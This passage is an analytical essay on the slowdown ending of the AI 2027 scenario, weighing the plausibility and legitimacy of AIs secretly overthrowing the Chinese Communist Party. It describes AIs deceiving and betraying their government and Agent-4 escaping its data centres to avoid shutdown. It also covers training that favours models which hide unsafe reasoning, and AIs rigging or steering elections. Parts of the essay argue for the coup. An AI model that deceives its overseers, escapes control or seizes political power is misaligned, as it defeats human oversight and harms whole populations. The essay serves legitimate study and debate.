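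Gyges also suspects that the story serves OpenAI, the company on which OpenBrain appears to be modelled. Gyges argues that it would be "extremely good" for such a company if the government shut down its competitors and gave it their hardware. S.K. points out that Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety, and Gyges answers that people who leave can keep most of their old employer's assumptions. S.K. also notes that the scenario devotes two sections to power grabs and to who rules the future. Gyges replies that this still buries its most alarming idea, that a company might take over the world. Those sections don't fit well with a sales pitch for OpenAI, but readers have to open boxes to see them, and they deal mainly with the danger to American democracy.

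### Coverage in China

Chinese readers have had less chance to argue about the ending. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, a qualitative study, found that Chinese-language reporting had "surgically" cut the scenario's sensitive material, including a democratic revolution, a coup against the CCP and Chinese AI that betrays the Party. The researchers found it curious that people in China could still open the AI 2027 website, which contains this material, without using a VPN to get around the country's internet controls.

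In the remaining coverage, some writers treated AI 2027 as a serious forecast and discussed alignment and US-China relations. Others dismissed it as alarmist or presented it as a science-fiction thought experiment. Many posts got very few views, likes or comments.

Several articles also gave the document's length as 76 pages when it has 71, and they often picked out the same milestones, so the researchers suspect that the writers copied from one another. Copying could also have spread the omissions, so a few cautious editors might account for much of the silence about the coup, with or without instructions from a censor. The published reactions are therefore weak evidence of what Chinese readers think of it. Someone who knew AI 2027 only from this coverage could have learned about the race with America and the danger of misaligned AI without hearing that the Chinese government falls in the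 hopeful ending.

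## Is the overthrow plausible, and would it be legitimate?

The coup in AI 2027 depends on five assumptions: that OpenBrain aligns a superintelligence within months, that China's leaders trust a misaligned AI with their security, that China stays close to America in AI despite having far fewer chips, that nobody else can mount a defence, and that the two AIs can hold each other to a secret bargain and carry it out without bloodshed. Evidence since April 2025 has made some of these more plausible and others less so.

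### Aligning a superintelligence in six months

In AI 2027's slowdown ending, the Oversight Committee votes to slow down in October 2027, and OpenBrain has an aligned model by January 2028 and an aligned superintelligence by April. Safer-1 is misaligned but reasons in English, so researchers use it as a test subject. They train it in many ways, read its reasoning to see which goals it learned, and keep the methods that seem to instil the right ones. They use these methods to produce Safer-2, which is aligned and whose reasoning humans can still read. Humans can't follow Safer-3's reasoning, but Safer-2 can, and from then on each model checks a stronger successor.

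Max Harms doubts that this would work. His *Thoughts on AI 2027* is one of a series of personal essays from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. Harms considers the race ending the only realistic one and thinks the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". He expects Agent-4 to have read AI 2027, see the vote coming and escape its data centres as a precaution. If OpenBrain shut it down there, it might campaign for recognition as a person while hosted by a country such as India or Russia.

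Harms also objects to the training method, because developers who select strongly for models that seem safe also select for models that hide unsafe thoughts. He agrees that OpenBrain takes a good step by not training the thoughts themselves to look nice, which avoids the crudest version of this mistake. But a team that tries dozens of methods and keeps the one with the most reassuring results still applies some of the same pressure. This seems the more serious objection, because it holds even if Agent-4 never escapes.

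The coup also requires alignment to be hard enough that China's quick fix fails, but easy enough that a few months of careful work solves it. If alignment were easier, DeepCent-2 would be loyal to China and would have no reason to betray it. If it were harder, Safer-4 would be misaligned too, and AI 2027's race ending would be more likely.

### Whether Beijing would trust its AI

The Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, now openly discusses loss of control over AI. Its November 2026 essay on the challenges of global AI governance, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原 [Qing Yuan], 2026), warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint. It adds that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that humans did not expect and could even threaten human survival, and it calls for keeping AI under human control at all times. Two months earlier, The Straits Times'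 *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that researchers at the American company Anthropic were warning about. A government that takes these risks seriously should be slower to let a superintelligence guard the computers on which it is being tested.

But the same essay recommends building AI into every stage of monitoring, safety testing, risk assessment and emergency response, because human regulators are too slow. This resembles the failure in the story, where AIs test DeepCent-2 in data centres that DeepCent-2 protects. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), China's leaders also encouraged local governments to speed up AI deployment across critical infrastructure after the success of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

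A government can fear misaligned AI in general and still trust a particular AI. In AI 2027, DeepCent and the Party are both wary at first, but they come to trust DeepCent-2 because it is useful and persuasive and China can't risk falling behind. Harms expects leaders like Xi Jinping to think about AI as they think about subordinates, and to conclude that they need better oversight rather than a fundamentally different kind of mind. He means this as an objection to the slowdown, since he doubts that Xi or Donald Trump would take misalignment so seriously, but it also makes Beijing's mistake easier to believe. The *Qiushi* essay is good evidence that the Party would know about the danger, but much weaker evidence that it would accept losing a race to avoid it.

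### Close in capability, far behind in chips

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (May 2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, while America kept a large advantage in total compute. That is still roughly the situation. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, place China at the frontier of the race to build models. China is still behind in chips.

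Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examine one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia, for the research group Epoch AI. They estimated its power capacity from satellite images of its cooling equipment, then combined this with sales data to work out which chips it holds. They estimate that it has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times that computing power. Epoch AI projects on its *Huawei Horinger* page that the site will grow to 141,000 H100 equivalents by early 2028.

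Comparing two sites doesn't give the ratio between two countries' computing power, but Huawei's sales indicate the scale of China's. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips, each equivalent to roughly 0.76 of an H100. That is about 690,000 H100s in total, compared with roughly 1.1 million at Colossus 2 alone. China also has older Huawei chips and foreign ones, so its real total is higher. Even so, the fivefold gap between OpenBrain and DeepCent may understate China's disadvantage.

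The gap also looks unlikely to close soon. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less total compute than Nvidia, and think it unlikely to catch up by 2030. One bottleneck is the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates in a longer report that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Looser export controls could shrink the gap quickly, though, because China is much less short of places to put chips. Everlyn and colleagues count over 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds there, compared with 56 in the United States.

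The bargain works only if China is behind in AI, but not too far behind. Safer-4 gets most of space because America is stronger, but only a powerful AI already working inside China's government could hand that government over in return. If the chip gap kept China from building a superintelligence at all, Safer-4 would have no one to make the deal with. Harms, on the other hand, would not be surprised if a centralised Chinese effort had drawn level or taken the lead by August 2027, using better algorithms to make up for its lack of hardware. DeepCent-2 could then demand much more than a few percent of space. The story puts China between these two cases, and the evidence from 2026 so far fits that fairly well.

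### Whether anyone could resist

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He finds this inconsistent with a world that has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest can fit buildings with sensors and air filters. Even a good chance that an attack would partly fail might be enough to deter it.

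He is mainly criticising the race ending, where the AI kills people with biological weapons. But he lists three conditions for a successful defence, and they apply to a coup too:

- Local authorities run physical security, and the leading AI does not control all of them.
- The leading AI can't hack everyone's defences at once.
- It doesn't control the flow of information so completely that nobody bothers to defend themselves.

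China gives up the first of these voluntarily when it builds DeepCent-2 into its armed forces, and the AIs don't need to hack defences they already run. China's leaders could still follow Buterin's advice to check a persuasive AI against another that is loyal to them and only slightly less capable. But in the story they have no such AI, because the state has merged the country's best researchers into one project, which helps it keep pace with America.

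Buterin's critique is more damaging to the claim that "similar events play out in other countries". Russia, for example, has nuclear weapons and two years to prepare, and in February 2028 it is already hinting at "strategic countermeasures". It has no leading AI to betray it, and AI 2027 doesn't mention it installing the treaty's chips. The scenario doesn't explain why governments like Russia's would fall or give way so easily.

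### A binding deal and a bloodless coup

Harms rejects most of the slowdown ending but agrees that superintelligences could probably work together to design a successor that would divide resources fairly. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander wonders whether two AIs might agree to edit each other's weights so that both want to keep a treaty. He also asks whether they could overdo it and get stuck in a regime that nobody intended.

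Avoiding bloodshed is probably harder than getting the AIs to cooperate. In May 2028 the robot army is much smaller than human armies, so by 2030 either it must have grown enormously or many Chinese soldiers must stand aside. The account of the coup doesn't mention China's nuclear weapons, although Safer-3 had warned that trying to defeat China could lead to nuclear war. An AI inside the command system might block a launch order or send troops to the wrong place, but a few officers who distrusted the network and gave orders in person could still get people killed.

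All five assumptions also have to be true. If each had a 70% chance given the ones before it, all five would hold only about 17% of the time. The 70% figure is only an illustration, and the coup was never meant to be likely in its details. A government losing control of the AIs that protect it is much easier to believe than the full story, in which the AIs then hand power to voters and nobody dies.

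### The case for the overthrow

If events go exactly as AI 2027 describes, the case for the coup is strong. Nobody dies, one-party rule ends in a country of more than a billion people, and voters choose the next government.

The scenario's passage on power grabs suggests another argument. Dictators have always depended on people who might refuse an order to shoot. A ruler with a loyal AI security service would no longer need them, and the AI Futures Project thinks such a ruler would have "an iron grip on power". If the Party ever obtained an AI that was truly loyal to it, Chinese protesters might never get another chance. On this view, the AIs that sabotage the crackdown only restore a chance that protesters were about to lose permanently because of AI.

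The coup is harder to credit with preventing a war, because the treaty does that in 2028, two years before the Party falls. The AIs could have made the same peace without overthrowing the Party. A defender of the coup could reply that the Party might have started a war later, but Consensus-1 exists to prevent that.

### Sovereignty, deception and consent

International law broadly protects states from this kind of interference. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a country may freely choose its political system and that coercing it over such choices is unlawful. Qing Yuan applies a similar principle to AI, asking countries both to respect one another's right to choose how they govern it and not to put their own security above everyone else's.

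A defender of the coup can reasonably answer that sovereignty belongs to the people rather than the Party, which never won a free national election. But that defense depends on what the Chinese people wanted, and AI 2027 supports either reading of the protests, as genuine or as started by the AIs. If they were genuine, the AIs removed an obstacle to the people's choice, but if the AIs started them, that choice was partly the AIs' own work.

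The elections raise the same problem. The AI Futures Project warns that AI-assisted politics in America could end in "a superficial democracy", with AIs rigging the vote or steering what people think, and the same concern applies to the Chinese vote. The result would be easier to trust if Chinese voters had honest AI advisers of their own and could elect a party that wanted to leave the American-led world government. But the new government would also inherit the 2028 treaty and an AI that puts the treaty above any later orders, so even a fair election might leave voters unable to change some of the most important decisions.

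Beijing's consent to that treaty does little to make the overthrow legitimate, because Beijing didn't know the real terms. DeepCent-2 told the lie, but the White House knew about it and signed. The deception would also make later agreements harder to reach, even if deceiving a dictatorship may seem a small wrong compared with ending one. Any government that learned what had happened would have good reason to refuse a treaty that AIs had designed or enforced, and those are the treaties countries would most need to slow down a race safely.

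Earlier interventions offer some guidance on whether the new democracy would last. In *Forced to Be Free?* (2013), Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten examined 70 cases of foreign-imposed regime change in the twentieth century and found that sponsoring elections and other democratic reforms was not enough to produce democracy. Success depended largely on conditions in the target country, especially wealth, a fairly homogeneous society and earlier experience of representative government. The China of 2030 would be very rich and comparatively homogeneous, despite large minorities in regions such as Tibet and Xinjiang, but it would have little experience of representative government.

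The study's findings apply only partly here. Human governments with limited knowledge and patience carried out the interventions it examined, and many of those involved war. A superintelligence might run a transition far better, and a bloodless one would leave fewer grievances. But even a competently run government could still answer to the foreign power that put it there rather than to its own voters, and that problem might get worse when the foreign power is so much stronger.

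### Why a bloodless option is dangerous

Alexander's post gives a reason to worry about such coups even if they work. He compares superintelligence to a monopoly on nuclear weapons. If America had the bomb and expected Russia to get it within a year, it could attack immediately and win, or accept a Cold War. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack, Alexander writes, and America refrained because "we weren't psychos". But with superintelligence, a leader might win through "a bloodless regime change". That removes much of the moral reason for restraint, so whoever gets superintelligence first has a strong incentive to use it immediately.

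A country that expects to get superintelligence three months after its rival can foresee this, and must choose between accepting defeat and doing something drastic, such as bombing the rival's data centres. Alexander thinks that at best this danger creates an opening for a deal, perhaps a joint international project. The strongest point in the coup's favour is that nobody dies in it, but that also makes the threat of a coup more credible and a war beforehand more likely.

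Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* doubts that governments would behave this way. It calls the President's "We win, they lose" strategy "extremely unrealistic", because great powers fear anything that undermines deterrence and try to keep the strategic balance stable. It also doesn't find it obvious that AI would give one country a decisive advantage, though it concedes that believing this might start an arms race. The review recalls that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed threatening or even starting a war to create a world government before the Soviet Union could build the bomb. It argues that, in hindsight, carrying out this proposal would have caused enormous suffering and the West would have lost its moral authority.

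That history is only partly reassuring. Russell's plan was repellent because so many people would have died, and a bloodless coup removes that objection. The review is more convincing when it argues that the runner-up would see any sign of such a plan as a threat to its existence. AI 2027 makes the runner-up's position even worse than Alexander suggests, because the deal China accepts includes the means to overthrow its government. A Chinese leader who found the story believable would have reason to distrust negotiations too, leaving fewer alternatives to an attack.

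### Who controls the AIs in America

The AI abilities that bring down the Party could also be used against American democracy. In a passage headed "So who rules the future?", the AI Futures Project argues that the Oversight Committee can't hold the real power indefinitely while leaving democratic politics alone. Cheap AI would help people investigate who runs their country, so they would eventually notice and demand that the committee hand over control. The committee would then have to comply or use its AIs to subvert democracy, and if it chose subversion, it could probably keep power forever. The AI Futures Project would also count it as subversion if the committee stayed hidden by permanently denying the public access to honest superintelligent AIs.

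The group considers both outcomes plausible. In the more hopeful one, some committee members want power to be widely shared and alert Congress or the press when others start plotting. Congress could do little against a committee that had every AI on its side. But if the committee is split, no faction can use all the AIs, and members may not want to defend an undemocratic position in public. Control could then pass to Congress, and perhaps from there to the public. Congress is larger than the committee, so it is more likely to include people who care about outsiders. If some members of Congress tried to seize power themselves, others might hold them off until the next election.

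In the other outcome, ambitious committee members purge their opponents, overrule them or placate them with small concessions. Some may act out of fear, since a more open government could use superintelligent investigators to uncover their past crimes. Safer-∞ could find them a nonviolent plan to take power with very little risk of failure, like the one it used in China. It could also keep elections going while steering public opinion towards whatever the committee wanted.

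The AI Futures Project thinks this struggle most likely took place in 2028, because Safer-4 could already predict it. By 2030 the committee's members probably know whether their hold on power is secure, even if nobody outside the committee does. So by the time the Chinese vote, Americans may have lost the ability to vote out the people who control the AIs without knowing it.
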